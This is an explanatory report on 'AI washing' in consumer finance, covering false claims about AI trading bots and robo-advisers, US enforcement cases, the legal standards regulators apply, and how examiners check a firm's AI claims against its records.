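# False Claims of AI Capability in Consumer Finance Marketing: How Regulators Check Them and Enforce the Law

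## False AI claims in the marketing of investments

AI washing means making false or exaggerated claims that a product or firm uses artificial intelligence (AI), or about what its AI can do. In consumer finance, these claims mostly promote investments and schemes for earning money at home, and the sellers range from licensed firms to thieves.

Global Predictions, a San Francisco investment adviser registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), advertised itself in 2023 as the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and promised forecasts driven by AI. The SEC (2024) found both claims false, and the firm paid a $175,000 penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

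Investment clubs on WhatsApp won people over with supposedly AI-generated trading tips, and those people then deposited money with Morocoin, a website that presented itself as a crypto trading platform. According to the SEC's *Complaint and Jury Trial Demand* (2025), no trading took place on Morocoin or two similar sites, and the sites and clubs together took at least $14 million from US investors.

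The term covers both cases, though they have little else in common. Global Predictions was a working business whose online platform recommended how clients should divide their money. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024), clients could talk to a chatbot that passed on the recommendations but did not produce them. Global Predictions' description of its business was false. The SEC could check it by asking for the company's records, and the company had no document to support its claim to be first. Clients may have trusted the advice more than it deserved, but they still decided for themselves what to do with their savings.

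Morocoin had no product to compare with the advertisement. The SEC's evidence is the kind police collect: company registrations that one person in Beijing paid for, internet accounts in China and Malaysia, and a trail of bank accounts and crypto wallets leading overseas. The SEC alleges that the AI claim was false, but the club members would have lost just as much if an excellent AI model had produced every tip, because the sites placed no trades.

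So the term "AI washing" describes the advertisement better than the offence. Cohen, Beguiristain and colleagues (2025) concede in *US enforcement agencies intensify scrutiny of AI washing* that the term has no precise definition yet, and use it for misstatements about the existence, extent or efficacy of a company's AI. Statements about efficacy can be called capability claims, because they describe what an AI product can do rather than whether it uses AI at all. For example, a firm can truthfully say that it has a model but lie about how well the model picks stocks.

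In milder cases, the dispute may be over what counts as AI. In *Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets*, Velikodny (2026) calls it AI washing to market ordinary regression models and spreadsheet automation as AI, because they lack adaptive learning. That distinction is hard to maintain, since regression appears in most machine-learning textbooks. It seems more useful to ask what the advertisement led customers to expect and whether they got it.

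### What people buy, and how the seller earns money

An AI trading bot is software marketed as using AI to place trades automatically or to issue buy and sell signals. In the simplest arrangement, the customer pays a monthly subscription and connects the program to their own brokerage or crypto account. The seller collects the subscription whether or not the trades make money, and may also collect a commission from the broker.

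In a riskier arrangement, customers give their money to an operator instead of receiving software. The operator promises to run the bot for them and share the profits. Coin Insider's *SEC Charges Texas Man in $12.3M AI Bot Fraud* describes one such case, filed by the SEC in May 2026. Nathan Fuller allegedly raised $12.3 million from about 150 investors by selling joint-venture interests in a crypto business. Fuller said its AI bots earned low-risk profits from arbitrage, which means buying an asset in one market and immediately selling it for more in another. The SEC alleges that the claim to use such bots was false.

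Operators may also make AI claims only after losing investors' money. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, or CFTC (2023), alleged that the operators of one commodity pool (a fund that gathers customers' money to trade futures, foreign exchange or other commodity interests) took about $5 million from 27 people and lost over $3.13 million of it trading currencies. According to the CFTC, they first told investors about an AI bot after these losses, saying it would win the money back. Licensed firms can face such cases too, and the law firm Seward & Kissel (2024) reported that the SEC had settled with a registered adviser over claims that it used AI for automated trading.

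Signal groups sell tips, usually through a chat app. Some charge a subscription. Others are free to join, and the organiser makes money another way, such as through a broker's commission on each new account. In the Morocoin case, the SEC says the money came from members' deposits. The groups in that case advertised on social media, sometimes with deepfake videos of well-known financial professionals. Inside each group, a "professor" commented on markets, an "assistant" dealt with members day to day, and participants posted screenshots of winning trades. The SEC believes some of these screenshots came from people in on the scheme. The tips built members' trust before the groups sent them to the fake platforms.

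A robo-adviser asks a customer about age, goals and tolerance for loss, then chooses a portfolio and keeps it in balance, usually for a flat subscription or a small yearly percentage of the money invested. Most robo-advisers run on preset rules. Velikodny notes that they rely on modern portfolio theory, a method from the 1950s for trading off expected return against risk, and that newer platforms use machine learning only for minor adjustments. This is a respectable way to invest, but firms are tempted to call it AI because their rules are hard to tell apart from a competitor's. Delphia, a Toronto robo-adviser, settled with the SEC over claims about its use of AI on the same day as Global Predictions.

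"Passive income" packages offer a business rather than an investment. The seller typically promises to build and run an online store for the buyer, using AI tools to make it profitable, for a large upfront fee and often a share of later sales or profits. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued one such seller, Automators, in August 2023 and another, Ascend Ecom, in September 2024. Because buyers pay most of the money upfront, such a seller does well even if every store fails, whereas a robo-adviser that charges a yearly percentage loses income when disappointed customers leave.

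### What automated trading can do

Automated trading is not in itself fraudulent. Computers place a large share of the orders in the world's stock, futures and currency markets. Big investors use programs to split an order into small pieces so that it moves the price less, and dealers use them to quote buying and selling prices all day. AI plays a part too. Cohen and colleagues describe companies that apply generative AI to news, social media posts and satellite images, then combine the results with models that analyse earnings, profitability and debt. For ordinary savers, software can rebalance a portfolio, invest a fixed sum every month, sell losing holdings to reduce a tax bill, and carry out their own trading rules at any hour.

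AI cannot supply high returns without risk. A trading rule earns money only while the pattern behind it lasts and few others act on it, because each purchase of a cheap asset pushes up its price. Traders also pay fees and the gap between buying and selling prices on every trade. A stronger AI model may find patterns that a weaker one misses, but professional traders can use strong models too, and they have better data and faster connections.

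Compounding the advertised return is one way to check the more extravagant offers. A bot that earned 1% every trading day would turn $10,000 into about $123,000 in a year of 252 trading days, and into about $18 million in three years. Its owner would have little reason to rent it out for $99 a month. The owner might have a reason if the strategy worked only with small sums, but it would then stop working once thousands of subscribers used it.

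### The regulators

No single US agency polices AI claims in finance. Each body covers certain firms or products, and the boundaries overlap.

| Body | Whom and what it covers |
|---|---|
| SEC | Stocks, bonds, funds and other securities; brokers and larger investment advisers; fraud by anyone in the sale of securities |
| CFTC | Futures, swaps and most leveraged currency trading by the public; commodity pools and trading advisers; fraud in commodities, including many crypto assets |
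| FTC | Deceptive selling to consumers in most of the economy, including business opportunities |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | Loans, bank accounts, payments and similar products; in general not firms that the SEC or CFTC regulates, when they act in that role |
| State securities regulators | Smaller investment advisers; brokers and investment offers within the state |
| State attorneys general | State consumer protection law and, in some states, securities fraud |
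| Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) | Member brokerage firms, including their advertising |
| National Futures Association (NFA) | Member firms in futures, swaps and retail currency trading, including their advertising |

FINRA and the NFA are self-regulatory bodies. Firms in the industry pay for them and, in most cases, must join. The bodies write rules, inspect members and punish violations; the SEC supervises FINRA, and the CFTC supervises the NFA. They have little power over non-members, so a website that never joined can ignore their rules and may even use their names. Cirkor, one of the platforms in the Morocoin case, claimed on its website to hold licences from both the NFA and the SEC, but the SEC alleges that it had neither.

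The Department of Justice brings criminal charges, which can lead to prison. The bodies in the table mostly seek penalties, repayment and bans, though some state authorities can also prosecute. Cohen and colleagues point out that the federal agencies have needed only existing anti-fraud laws for this work.

### Complaints, settled orders and judgments

The SEC's accounts of Morocoin and Fuller are allegations because they come from complaints. When an agency files a complaint to open a case, it states what it believes happened, and no judge or jury has yet tested those claims.

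A settled order comes from the agency itself. According to the SEC's *Rescission of Policy Regarding Denials in Settlements of Enforcement Actions* (2026), the accused firm signs an offer, and if the Commission accepts it, the terms go into an order. The order usually contains findings, as the one against Global Predictions does. The agency that made the accusation writes these findings, and the firm has typically neither admitted nor denied them. Parties can also settle in court, where the defendant signs a consent and the judge enters a consent judgment on the agreed terms.

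Many judgments against online trading schemes are default judgments, which a court enters when the defendant never answers the complaint. The judge then generally takes the complaint's factual allegations as true, without requiring proof at trial. In March 2025 an Arizona court entered a default judgment against Debiex, a purported crypto platform. The order requires over $2.2 million in restitution and a penalty of $221,466, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Recovery of Nearly $2.3M for Victims* (2025). The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas' *Order for Final Judgment by Default, Permanent Injunction, Restitution* (2023) ended the case against Cornelius Steynberg, who ran Mirror Trading International, a pool that claimed to trade with an AI bot.

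In June 2026 a Colorado court ordered AI Financial Education Foundation to pay $1,182,254, also by default. According to the SEC (2026), the charges concerned Form ADV, a filing that investment advisers make. The firm had listed a Denver-area office whose actual occupant had never heard of it, and had claimed to advise a private fund that the SEC could not find. Despite the firm's name, the case did not address whether it had any AI.

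From 1972, the SEC settled only with parties who promised not to publicly deny its allegations, and the CFTC had a similar policy from 1998. The SEC dropped its policy in May 2026, and the CFTC did the same in June with *Rescission of Policy Relating to the Acceptance of Settlements* (2026), published in the Federal Register. Neither agency will enforce the old promises, so Global Predictions and other firms that settled with the SEC can now publicly say it was wrong. Neither agency knew of any case it had tried to reopen because a party broke such a promise. Both can still settle without an admission. A finding in a settled order therefore still deserves more weight than a bare allegation, because the firm accepted a sanction when it could have fought, but less than a proved fact.

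### Where the term came from

Critics of corporate environmental claims have spoken of "greenwashing" since 1986, and in July 2017 the research firm Gartner (2017) applied the idea to software, complaining that vendors were "AI washing" by using the AI label too freely. Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, used the phrase in a speech that *Navigating New Frontiers in Regulatory Enforcement*, by White & Case, dates to 5 December 2023. "One shouldn't greenwash, and one shouldn't AI wash," he told companies (Bracewell, 2023). The SEC had already brought cases over similar conduct. Mayer Brown lists cases from 2011 and 2018 over "quant" strategies, which choose investments by mathematical model, a robo-adviser case from 2022, and a 2023 case over claims of environmental and social screening. In all of these areas, the SEC complained that advisers did not manage money the way they said they did,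 and Mayer Brown advises them to "say what you do and do what you say". Velikodny also compares AI washing to the case of BNY Mellon Investment Adviser, which paid $1.5 million because many holdings in its funds had no record of the ethical quality review that it had advertised.

### Timeline

- June 2022: The CFTC sues Mirror Trading International and Steynberg.
- 24 April 2023: A federal court in Texas enters a default judgment against Steynberg.
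- 8 August 2023: The FTC sues Automators over online stores that it marketed with claims about AI.
- 5 December 2023: Gensler warns companies against AI washing.
- 18 March 2024: The SEC announces its first AI-washing settlements with investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions.
- 25 September 2024: The FTC announces Operation AI Comply, a group of cases that includes Ascend Ecom.
- 22 December 2025: The SEC sues Morocoin, two other platforms and four investment clubs.
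- 18 May 2026: The SEC stops requiring defendants who settle to promise not to deny the allegations; the CFTC follows on 8 June.
- 28 May 2026: The SEC sues Fuller over the alleged AI bots.
- 26 June 2026: A federal court in Colorado enters a default judgment against AI Financial Education Foundation.

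## Sorting the claims in an advertisement and choosing the law

An advertisement for an AI trading bot usually mixes several kinds of claim, and an investigator needs different evidence to disprove each one. The advertisement below and the bot it describes are invented.

> **Pelloway AI: the smartest way to trade.** Our neural network reads 40,000 news stories a day and picks every trade with no human input. It calls tomorrow's market direction correctly 87% of the time. Pelloway accounts grew 212% last year. Start with $500 and earn $3,000 a month while you sleep. SEC registered. "I quit my job in March!" (Dana, Ohio)

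### Six kinds of claim

The phrase "our neural network" is a claim that a piece of AI exists. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers that its makers adjust by training it on data. The claim is false if Pelloway runs on a short list of fixed rules, or if there is no software at all.

The rest of that sentence is about how Pelloway uses the network. The owners could have a real neural network and still be lying, for instance if the network only drafts the customer newsletter while someone in the office picks the trades. An investigator can disprove this claim by tracing a trade from the broker's record back to whatever produced the order. Delphia, the Toronto robo-adviser, made a false claim of this kind when it told clients that their personal data was helping to train its algorithm. According to Latham & Watkins' *SEC Announces First-Ever Enforcement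 Actions for "AI Washing"* (2024), the SEC accepted that Delphia may have intended to use machine learning this way, but found that it never did.

The 87% figure is a claim of stated accuracy. It is false if comparing a dated list of every prediction with what the market did next gives a lower number. The investigator also has to find out what Pelloway counted. "Market direction" could mean the direction of one share or a whole index, and a bot that predicts only on easy days will score better than one that must predict every day.

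The 212% is a claim about past returns, and brokers' statements for all the accounts would show whether it is true. It is false if it comes from one lucky account or a backtest (a calculation of how a strategy would have performed on past data), or if Pelloway counted customers' new deposits as growth.

The advertisement also promises an income of $3,000 a month on $500, which is a return of 600% a month. Nobody can prove a forecast wrong on the day it is published. But Pelloway is also telling readers that it has grounds for the figure, and an investigator can disprove that by finding out what earlier buyers earned. Financial Planning's *Beware, boasters* reports that the SEC objected to a claim of much smaller gains, when Global Predictions said its model offered a 3% to 6% "boost to returns".

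"SEC registered" is the quickest claim to check, because the register is public. Public filings can disprove other claims about a firm's standing. According to Financial Planning, Global Predictions stated on its website that it had $6 billion in assets under management but reported zero in its annual filing.

An investigator who finds a working neural network in Pelloway's office has therefore confirmed only one of the six claims. "The smartest way to trade" is not among the six, because no record could prove it false. Lawyers call this puffery, meaning praise too vague for a reasonable person to rely on.

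### What the whole advertisement implies

If Dana exists, bought the bot and quit a job in March, the testimonial is true. But it appears next to a promise of $3,000 a month, so readers will assume that the bot's profits allowed Dana to quit and could do the same for them. If Dana left for a better-paid job, the advertisement is misleading even though the testimonial is accurate.

The FTC judges an advertisement by the net impression it leaves on a reasonable consumer. The SEC's Marketing Rule applies a similar test to advertisements by investment advisers registered with the SEC. It prohibits information that is reasonably likely to lead readers to an untrue conclusion about a material fact. *Investment Adviser Marketing* (2021), the release adopting the rule, gives the example of an adviser who truthfully advertises that over a hundred clients have stayed for more than ten years, but whose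 clients mostly leave quickly. In another example, an adviser with two clients truthfully says that all its clients have made profits.

A reviewer can list what a typical reader would believe after reading the advertisement, then check each belief as if the seller had stated it. Readers of Pelloway's advertisement would probably believe that a bot with 87% accuracy makes money, but such a bot can lose money. If 87 winning trades earn $10 each and 13 losing trades lose $100 each, the bot gains $870 and loses $1,300, a net loss of $430 on every hundred trades.

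Readers may also believe that the SEC has examined and approved the bot. Under the U.S. Code, a registered adviser may not imply in any way that a federal agency has approved it or judged its abilities. The adviser may say that it is registered, if that is true and it does not misrepresent what registration means.

The claim "picks every trade with no human input" implies that a program alone is enough to choose investments. The SEC warned in 2021 that an adviser may mislead people by suggesting that a graph, chart or formula can by itself determine which securities to buy or sell. Whether the suggestion misleads depends on the adviser's disclosures and on how far its advice relies on the formula alone. A neural network is a formula, so the warning seems to fit trading bots well.

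The SEC considers a general disclaimer about untypical results insufficient to fix a misleading testimonial. It suggests that the adviser state plainly that the testimonial is unrepresentative and link to all of its testimonials or to a representative sample.

A true statement can also mislead by leaving something out. Investors accuse CVS Health of hiding how much of its profit came from using AI, nearly the reverse of AI washing. A federal judge in New York let part of the case continue over what Law360's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* calls "actionable half-truths" about the effects of that use. Consumers have brought similar complaints about AI products that plainly exist. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that a federal magistrate judge in California found Anthropic's advertising "plausibly misleading" and let part of a proposed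 class action go ahead. The dispute is over how much use buyers got from the top-tier versions of the chatbot Claude.

### What each agency must prove

After sorting the claims, an agency needs a law that covers the seller and fits the evidence. The laws differ mainly in the state of mind the agency has to prove. Some require scienter, which means intent to deceive or recklessness about whether a statement is true. Others require only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care, and a few require neither.

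| Provision | Who is covered | State of mind | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers Act section 206(1) | Any investment adviser, towards clients and prospective clients | Scienter | Messages showing that the adviser knew the model was not running |
| Advisers Act section 206(2) | The same | Negligence | The advertisement beside the firm's code and trading records |
| Advisers Act section 206(4) | Any investment adviser, through rules that the SEC writes | Negligence | Breach of a particular SEC rule |
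| Marketing Rule, 206(4)-1 | Advisers that are, or should be, registered with the SEC | Negligence | No support for a factual claim when the SEC asks for it |
| Securities Act section 17(a)(1) | Anyone offering or selling securities | Scienter | Internal warnings, faked demonstrations |
| Securities Act section 17(a)(2) and (3) | The same | Negligence | Offering documents, and records of the money they brought in |
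| Exchange Act section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Anyone, in connection with a purchase or sale of securities | Scienter | As for section 17(a)(1) |
| Commodity Exchange Act section 4b | Anyone dealing for or with another person in futures, or in most leveraged currency trades with the public | Scienter | False account statements, bank records |
| Commodity Exchange Act section 4o | Operators of commodity pools, trading advisers and their staff, registered or not | Scienter for schemes to defraud; courts have not required it for practices that operate as a fraud | Advertisements beside the pool's trading results |
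| Commodity Exchange Act section 6(c)(1) and Rule 180.1 | Anyone, in connection with swaps, futures or the sale of a commodity | Scienter | Messages, crypto wallet records |
| FTC Act section 5 | Most businesses, though not banks | None | The advertisement, and the seller's lack of support for it |
| Business Opportunity Rule | Sellers of business opportunities | None for a violation; actual or implied knowledge for civil penalties | A missing disclosure document, or no written support for earnings claims |
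| Consumer Financial Protection Act, on deceptive acts | Providers of consumer financial products, and their service providers | None; penalties rise with recklessness or knowledge | Advertisements, scripts, customer accounts |

In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC must prove scienter under section 10(b), Rule 10b-5 and section 17(a)(1), but not under section 17(a)(2) or (3). The Court relied on the wording of the statutes, reading terms such as "manipulative" and "device" in section 10(b) to mean knowing and intentional misconduct. The Advisers Act has a similar split. Section 206(1) covers schemes "to defraud", while section 206(2) covers any practice that "operates as a fraud" on clients, whatever the adviser intended.

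The Marketing Rule makes the SEC's job easier still. An adviser that states a material fact in an advertisement must have a reasonable basis for believing that it could support the statement on demand, though it need not keep a file for each advertisement. The SEC first proposed to ban any material claim that an adviser had not substantiated, but narrowed the rule after advisers objected that they would have to keep evidence for every sentence they published. If an adviser cannot produce support when the SEC asks, the SEC presumes that it had no reasonable basis. If Pelloway were a registered adviser, the SEC could ask where the 87% came from instead of testing the bot to show that its accuracy was really 52%. If Pelloway had no answer, that would normally be enough. The FTC also expects advertisers to have their evidence before they make a claim.

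The Marketing Rule does not require advisers to have support for statements that are clearly opinions. The rest of the rule still applies to those opinions, so an adviser who puts "we think" in front of a false figure can still violate the rule.

### Why negligence is easier to prove

Suppose that in January Pelloway's engineer replaces the neural network with a few fixed rules because the network is losing money. In March the founder, who does not write code, approves the advertisement.

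To prove negligence, the SEC needs the advertisement, the January change to the code, and some reason to think that a careful founder would have checked with the engineer before publishing. All of that comes from ordinary business records. To prove scienter, it has to show that the founder knew the network was off, or that the danger of misleading customers was so obvious that the founder must have been aware of it. A January email from the engineer telling the founder that the network was off would be enough. If they only discussed it in person, the engineer's testimony may be the SEC's only evidence.

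The first AI-washing orders rested on provisions that don't require proof of intent. According to Latham & Watkins, both Delphia and Global Predictions agreed to orders under section 206(2), which a firm can violate through negligence. The SEC also found negligence in its order against Rimar, another firm that claimed to trade with AI.

The case against Albert Saniger shows how much more evidence scienter requires than negligence. Saniger founded Nate, whose shopping app supposedly used AI to complete purchases. In *Alberto Saniger Mantinan, a/k/a Albert Saniger* (2025), the SEC alleges that he raised over $42 million with false statements about that AI. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* describes allegations that contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand, and that Saniger restricted access to a dashboard showing the rate of automation and moved investors' orders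 to the front of the queue so that the app would seem to work smoothly. The call centre would be enough to show negligence, but the alleged concealment supports scienter because someone hiding manual work presumably knew about it. Saniger pleaded not guilty to the parallel criminal charges, and as of mid-2026 the court had set a status conference for 5 November 2026. Quinn Emanuel call Saniger's the first case over AI disclosures to head for trial instead of settling.

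Honest warnings can defeat a claim of scienter. In December 2025 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal of an investor suit alleging that Tesla had exaggerated its self-driving technology. Pao, Waxman and Piroli (2026), in *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation*, explain that Tesla had told investors the technology was "highly complex" and still changing. The court thought this made it harder to infer from the missed deadlines that Tesla had lied. A bot seller could try the same defence for a late product, but it would be a poor defence for a claim about last year's returns, because those are already a matter of fact.

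### Matching the law to the product

Pelloway's advertisement leaves out what the bot trades and who holds the money, and the choice of law depends largely on those two facts.

If Pelloway rents out software that buys shares in each customer's own account, the SEC would probably treat it as an investment adviser, meaning a business paid to advise on securities. Pelloway might answer that it is a publisher. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Advisers Act does not cover genuine publications that give all their readers the same impersonal advice. That argument could work for a group that sends every subscriber the same signals, but it is weaker for a bot that trades in a customer's account, because doing so is not much like publishing.

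If Pelloway pools customers' money and trades it, each customer's share of the pool is likely to be a security, because customers have invested in a joint enterprise and expect profits from someone else's work. Sections 17(a) and 10(b) then apply to anyone selling those shares, licensed or not. If the pool trades futures or currencies, it is also a commodity pool, and the CFTC can use sections 4b and 4o.

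The FTC can use section 5 in most of these cases without proving what the seller knew, although it is hard to get refunds under that section alone. The FTC's narrower Business Opportunity Rule requires the seller of a covered business to give buyers a disclosure document at least seven days before they sign or pay, and to have written support for any earnings claim. An AI-run online store can fall under the rule if the seller promises to provide customers or sales outlets, but a plain subscription to a trading bot usually does not. The Consumer Financial Protection Act matters most for AI in lending, payments and banking.

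Many trading bots buy and sell crypto, where the boundary between agencies is harder to draw. In a spot trade, the buyer pays for the asset and receives it immediately, rather than buying a future or another contract based on its price. Courts have accepted that Bitcoin and similar assets are commodities, so the CFTC can sue over fraud in spot sales under section 6(c)(1) and Rule 180.1. Historically, that power has let it sue after a fraud but not license or inspect ordinary spot exchanges. The CFTC has broader powers when members of the public trade with borrowed money and do not receive the coins within 28 days, because the law then treats the trade much like a future.

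The SEC can act when the seller offers a security, even if the money ends up in crypto. It sued Nathan Fuller on that basis, over interests in a crypto joint venture. In July 2025 the House of Representatives passed the CLARITY Act, a bill that would require spot exchanges for "digital commodities" to register with the CFTC. Agencies don't need that bill to sue over a fake bot, because they already have fraud powers. The CFTC may still have to show that the lie was connected to a sale of the commodity, which could be difficult if the customer only rented software.

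### Materiality and puffery in court

A false statement breaks most of these laws only if it is material, meaning important enough to affect a reasonable investor's or consumer's decision. If Pelloway advertises that its network processes 40,000 news stories a day and the real number is 38,000, the error is not material because it would not affect anyone's decision. The claim would be material if Pelloway had no network at all, because customers would not be getting what they paid for.

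The seller put the neural network at the top of the advertisement, presumably because it helps to sell subscriptions. For much the same reason, the FTC presumes that an advertiser's express claims are material. The seller could still argue that customers care only about profits and would have bought the bot whatever was inside it, and this might be true of some customers.

Most court rulings on puffery in AI claims come from shareholders' suits against listed companies. One of the clearest concerns Upstart, which uses an AI model to judge whether borrowers will repay. In September 2023, Algenon Marbley, a federal judge in Ohio, let part of an investors' suit against the company go ahead (Bloomberg Law, *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors' AI Suit*, 2023). According to the legal news service Mealey's (2023), he treated statements that the AI had "magical" abilities and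 would "shine" in risky times as puffery. The claim that the model could approve more loans at lower rates than traditional systems in such times was different because investors could check it. Shareholders sued Upstart again in April 2026, after results from an update to its AI model disappointed investors (The D&O Diary, *Lending Platform Hit with AI-Related Securities Suit*, 2026).

Judge Jesse Furman of the federal court in Manhattan issued a similar ruling on GigaCloud, an online marketplace, on 27 January 2025, according to A&O Shearman's *SDNY Grants In Part And Denies In Part Motion to Dismiss Claims* (2025). He dismissed claims about general praise of the company's technology as "vague corporate-speak", as the legal newspaper Daily Journal quotes him. But GigaCloud had also stated that it used "complex AI software" in its infrastructure, while the investors alleged that it relied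 on manual computations and needed 100 IT employees to keep things going. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) explains that the judge found this allegation sufficient, largely because employees in IT and the supply chain supported it. GigaCloud later agreed to pay $2.75 million, and the court approved the settlement in October 2025, according to Kessler Topaz's *GigaCloud Technology Inc. Securities Fraud Class Action*. The ruling shows what investors must allege to get a case started, but it does not establish that GigaCloud lied.

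Lawyers disagree about what to learn from a March 2025 ruling on General Motors and Cruise, its self-driving car business. The judge dismissed claims over the phrase "fully driverless" but allowed claims over "Level 4 autonomy", a category in an engineering standard. Pao and colleagues conclude that technical terms are riskier than plain English, because a judge who does not understand a term will hesitate to dismiss a claim about it. Law360 instead attributes the dismissal to the companies' disclosures. They had consistently said that "fully driverless" meant no safety driver in the car, and had disclosed that remote operators helped. The same judge allowed a claim over the phrase "the human out of the loop", because investors could reasonably take it to mean that no human was involved. That phrase is fairly plain English, so Law360's explanation seems better. The outcome depended on whether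 the companies had told investors that people did part of the work. Pelloway's "no human input" is close enough to "the human out of the loop" to be a concern.

Wording an AI claim as an opinion helps the company defend it. A federal judge in California dismissed an investor suit against the software company GitLab in August 2025, and Pao and colleagues attribute this partly to GitLab's use of "we believe", "we think" and "we feel". The investors' case was also weak because none of the three former employees who complained about GitLab's AI named a feature that fell short.

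References to data make a claim less likely to be treated as too vague to sue over. In an earlier Tesla case, according to the Daily Journal, the court dismissed the suit but distinguished between two kinds of statement. It found a wish to "get as close to perfection as possible" too vague, but not statements that safety "bears out in the statistics".

A vague boast such as "state-of-the-art AI" may also lose its legal protection when the product does not exist. Labaton's *Consequences Clear for Firms that are AI Washing* reports that a court allowed claims over that phrase against Sema4, a health data company whose investors said that its platform did not exist or lacked the promised abilities. Labaton represents investors in such suits, so it has an interest in a broad reading of the case. But a Delaware judge, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick, has since taken a similar view. Bloomberg Law's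 *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that she granted partial summary judgment, deciding part of a case without a trial because the important facts were not in real dispute. Bloomberg Law reads the decision to mean that a company can be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by presenting its AI as a working product when it is not.

Investors lose many of these suits. Law360 counted nine rulings on motions to dismiss in AI cases filed between January 2023 and June 2025, and the company won at least part of its motion in all nine. AI cases were no more likely than others to survive. Regulators should do better than private investors. Investors suing for fraud under section 10(b) must show that they relied on the false statement and lost money because of it, and they must give detailed grounds for suspecting scienter before they can demand the company's documents.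 The SEC does not have to prove reliance or loss, and it can demand documents before it sues.

The audience also matters, because a phrase that counts as puffery in a call with analysts could easily mislead in an advertisement to the public. Shareholders in General Motors can read long filings that explain what "driverless" means, but someone who sees Pelloway's advertisement on a phone probably reads nothing else. The SEC calls the audience a key factor in applying the Marketing Rule and says that retail investors may need more information than institutions do.

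### Whether anyone must define AI

None of the laws in the table defines AI. Congress defined it in 2020, in a law about federal research programmes, as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. A spreadsheet that recommends buying whenever a share's price rises above its 50-day average would arguably qualify, so a seller could use this definition to defend calling almost any product AI. A narrow definition would go out of date as methods change.

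Latham & Watkins note that in its first orders on AI claims, the SEC did not decide whether the technology in either case would have counted as AI if the firms had used it. Delphia had never built what it described, and Global Predictions could not support what it claimed. In both cases the SEC compared the firm's own description with the facts, so it did not need to define "AI".

This works whenever the seller gives some detail. Pelloway claims to have a neural network that reads news and picks trades, so an investigator can look for one. It works less well when the seller has a real product and the only complaint is that it is called AI. Investors in Oddity Tech, a beauty and wellness company, are suing over its AI claims after a short seller (a trader who profits when a share price falls) described the technology as a basic questionnaire. The company's motion to dismiss was still pending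 when Bloomberg Law published *AI-Related Securities Suits Coalesce Around Recurring Themes* (2026). If investors reasonably expected a system that learns from millions of customers and the company only had a fixed list of questions, they were misled under almost any definition of AI.

In some intermediate cases, the software is a simple statistical model and the advertisement promises only "AI-powered" advice. The economic consultancy Keystone suggests that courts may dismiss words such as "AI-driven", on their own, as general optimism. Customers who bought because of that label alone may therefore have no remedy unless the seller made other claims.

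### Whether AI needs its own rule

Those who think existing law is enough can point to a long record of earlier cases. Quinn Emanuel compares the AI cases with the SEC's actions over Theranos, whose blood-testing machine could run only a limited number of tests, and Nikola, whose founder allegedly promoted a truck with a video of it rolling downhill. The SEC needed no special rule for either technology. It alleged in both cases that someone had raised money by lying about what a machine could do, as it does in the AI cases.

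The strongest complaint is probably that liability depends so much on the seller's legal status. If Pelloway is a registered adviser, carelessness about the 87% claim is enough for a violation. If it sells the same bot for spot crypto trading, the CFTC must prove intent or recklessness. A buyer cannot tell from the advertisement which standard applies, and would not expect the less regulated seller to have more room for error.

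Existing law also makes it safer for a company to make a vague promise of "magical" AI than to give a figure. Pao and colleagues expect companies to move towards broader and less precise descriptions, a trend they call unfortunate. A new rule requiring sellers to state what their model does and which parts of the work people do would help buyers more than another ban on lying.

The SEC's one attempt at a rule for this kind of technology addressed conflicts of interest rather than false claims. In July 2023 it proposed requiring brokers and investment advisers to identify conflicts in their use of predictive data analytics, and to eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. For example, a firm that earns money from each trade might use an app that learns which notifications make customers trade more often. Fraud law may not cover this practice, because the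 firm can exploit customers without telling them anything false.

The proposal covered any algorithm, model or similar process that predicts or guides investment behaviour, a definition that critics said would include ordinary spreadsheets. In a letter to the SEC, IILF, a legal institute that is paid for its work, including drafting such letters, said the agency had already achieved many of the proposal's objectives and could make further progress by issuing guidance. If the SEC still wanted a rule, IILF argued, it should start again with a new proposal. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, along with 13 others, and said that any future rule in these areas would need a new proposal.

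The withdrawal made little difference to AI washing. The proposed rule was about how firms use technology that works, and Pelloway's advertisement is already illegal without it. Existing prohibitions on false claims seem adequate, and section 5 of the FTC Act already covers many careless sellers who are not investment advisers. It would be more useful to extend the Marketing Rule's requirement to support claims on request to everyone who sells trading software to the public. This rule would not need to define AI, because it could apply to any factual claim about how the software works or what it earns. It would not stop thieves who hide overseas and ignore the regulator's letters.

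## Checking that the AI exists and does what is said

A registered investment adviser must let the SEC inspect its records, and the SEC's examiners inspect firms routinely, often without suspecting wrongdoing. They came across Delphia's false claims during one of these inspections. Examiners cannot fine anyone, but they can refer a firm to the SEC's enforcement lawyers, who can demand documents and question people under oath. According to Mayer Brown, the SEC also ran a "sweep" in late 2023, asking various advisers for information about AI.

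Regulators check a firm's AI claims mostly by comparing them with records the firm produces every day for reasons unrelated to its advertising, such as office, payroll and bank records.

### From the claim to the code

The first step is to collect every version of the claim, with dates. An adviser may describe its AI in its brochure (the part of Form ADV that clients receive), on its website, in press releases, in welcome emails, on social media and in slides for investors. These versions often differ, and a firm that corrects one may forget to correct the others.

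Pelloway, the invented seller, claims that its neural network picks every trade. An examiner could check this by tracing a single trade, such as a purchase of 200 shares at 10:42 on 3 March. The broker's record shows which connection sent the order. Pelloway's server log shows which program was running, and the saved history of its code includes the version in use that day. If that version is forty lines of fixed rules, the network did not pick the trade. The network may have picked some of the others, so the examiner then repeats the check on a random sample.

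An examiner who works backwards doesn't have to prove that Pelloway has no neural network anywhere, which would be close to impossible. Working backwards also keeps the examiner from inspecting the wrong system, because Pelloway might have a good network that has never sent an order.

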